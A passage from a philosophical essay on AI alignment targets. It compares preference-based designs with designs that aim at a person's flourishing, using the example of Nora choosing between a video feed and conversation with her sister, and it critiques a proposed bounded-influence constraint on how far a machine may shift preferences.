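Here x is the state of the world, θ is the person's preferences in all their layers, b is her beliefs, and a is what the machine does. The letter m is how designers have arranged the interaction, for example how the screen frames her options. In the formula, all five together determine how likely each possible next state is. So what Nora believes and wants next month depends partly on the machine and partly on its designers. The machine can't observe θ or b, so it has to infer them.

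The machine's aim is to increase R\*, her true well-being over the whole period, which includes both objective flourishing and satisfied preferences. Nobody can observe R\* either, so the machine works from an estimate, within five constraints. Kanwal and Tran call these "meta-preferences", but designers impose them, and they need not match Nora's own wishes about what she wants. The feed is a good test of them:

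| Constraint | What designers limit | Could the feed pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Conflict between layers of preference | Yes, if her goals and values soon shift to match |
| Reflective endorsement | Her dissatisfaction with the whole period, by her preferences at the end | Yes, if she has come to like it |
| Bounded influence | How far her preferences move from a baseline | Depends on the baseline |
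| Epistemic integrity | Growth of factual error in the beliefs behind her preferences | Yes, if she knows how the feed works |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | Loss of future options while the machine is unsure what she wants | Perhaps not, since it takes up her time |

The constraint on influence looks the most promising, and a numerical example shows how it works. Suppose that Nora's desire for conversation would stay at 2 out of 10 without the machine, but with it rises by 1 each month until it reaches 7 and then stays there. Kanwal and Tran add up the gap from the baseline at every step, which over a year gives 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + (8 × 5), or 50. A desire for the feed that grew at the same rate would also score 50, because the formula measures how far she has moved and not what she has moved toward. It also penalizes lasting changes more than passing ones. If her desire rose to 7 for one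 month and then returned to 2, the score would be only 5.

They add a cap on the gap at each step and describe it as a limit on how fast preferences may shift. But as written, it limits how far Nora's preferences can be from the baseline at any time. With a cap of 3, her desire for conversation could never rise above 5, however slowly it grew.

The choice of baseline therefore settles much of the decision about how Nora spends her evenings. Kanwal and Tran suggest that minimal intervention may suit some settings, while in education the right comparison may be a human tutor. If the baseline is a machine that leaves Nora alone, teaching her to love conversation scores 50. If the baseline is a machine that behaves like her friend and would also have led her to love conversation, teaching her scores 0 and leaving her in the garden scores 50.

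In this model, the objective part of R\* gives the clearest support for conversation over the feed. If understanding her sister is part of Nora's flourishing and watching videos isn't, the machine has a reason to encourage the first. The proposal therefore relies on something like an objective list or a hybrid theory. But Kanwal and Tran don't say what flourishing includes. The machine would have to estimate it from Nora's behavior, feedback and language, all of which it can influence. They acknowledge that their model can't determine what a machine should do until someone decides which changes count as improvements. They have not implemented it, and they leave the distance measure, the tolerances and the baseline for later research.

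### The case for keeping preferences

A preference-based designer can accept many of these criticisms and answer that preferences already cover them. Like Russell, he can keep the machine uncertain about what people want, so that it has reason to ask first and to let them overrule it. He can aim it at informed preferences, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept as a partial solution when people's preferences change because they have learned something. He can also count preferences about preferences, such as Nora's wish that nobody manipulate her.

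A defender of preferences could also explain norms in terms of preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine that most users would enjoy a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted stories, and suggest giving copyright holders a veto out of respect for their claims. But they add that one could also understand the veto as a policy that everyone would prefer on reflection. The defender will say the same about many of the other norms they discuss.

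His strongest argument is that his machine can learn from its mistakes, while a machine with a fixed idea of flourishing may not. If his machine wrongly guesses that Nora would like cheesecake, she says no and it learns from her answer. If the other machine's idea of flourishing includes dinner parties, it may treat her turning one down as a sign that she needs more help. Someone also has to choose that idea, and a company that chose badly would be wrong about millions of people at once.

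Edelman and colleagues reply that preference-based designers make such choices too. These designers must decide what counts as full information and whether addiction disqualifies a choice. They must also decide what to ask, because nobody can put every possible comparison to a person. To find out whether someone values integrity, for example, a designer has to know that questions about lies and broken promises are relevant.

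This shows that no design is neutral, but not that every design gives designers equal power. A designer who chooses the questions still leaves Nora free to give answers the designer didn't expect. Deference protects her as long as her answers are her own. It protects her least against the feed, which can shape her answers before anyone asks. Making the machine uncertain about her preferences doesn't solve this either, because it could become quite sure of a preference that it had produced itself. A rule against tampering with higher-order wishes would help, but it rests on the value of self-government rather than on preferences.

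### Suggesting without deciding

The main disagreement is over whether a machine can help people find what is worth wanting without deciding it for them. Nora's friend does this when she tells Nora that conversation is good, explains why, invites her to dinner, and takes no for an answer. Designers could build a machine that makes suggestions, gives reasons Nora can check, and stops when she tells it to. They would be relying on some view about what is worthwhile, because the machine would have to suggest conversation and not roof tiles. But Nora would still decide whether to take the suggestion.

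The comparison with a friend has limits. Nora has known her friend for years and can hear other opinions from her sister and the neighbors. A single machine that advised millions of people could push them all in the same direction, and it might be far more persuasive than any friend. Having many machines with different standards, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend, would reduce this danger if people consulted more than one.

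The preference-based designer could build a machine that behaves almost identically, but he would regard its suggestions as guesses about what Nora might come to like. Suppose she accepts one and has dinners with her sister all winter. She comes to understand her sister much better but finds the dinners tedious throughout. Both machines should then stop suggesting them.

But Nora might ask whether she is still missing something. The preference-based machine could say only that it has found no sign that she would want more of these evenings, however well she understood them. A machine with an objective target could tell her that she is missing something, if its designers had good grounds for including conversation in the target. The moral graph could provide such grounds if most people judged that those who learn to listen become wiser. Their judgment would be weak evidence about Nora, though,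 because she has listened all winter and disagrees.
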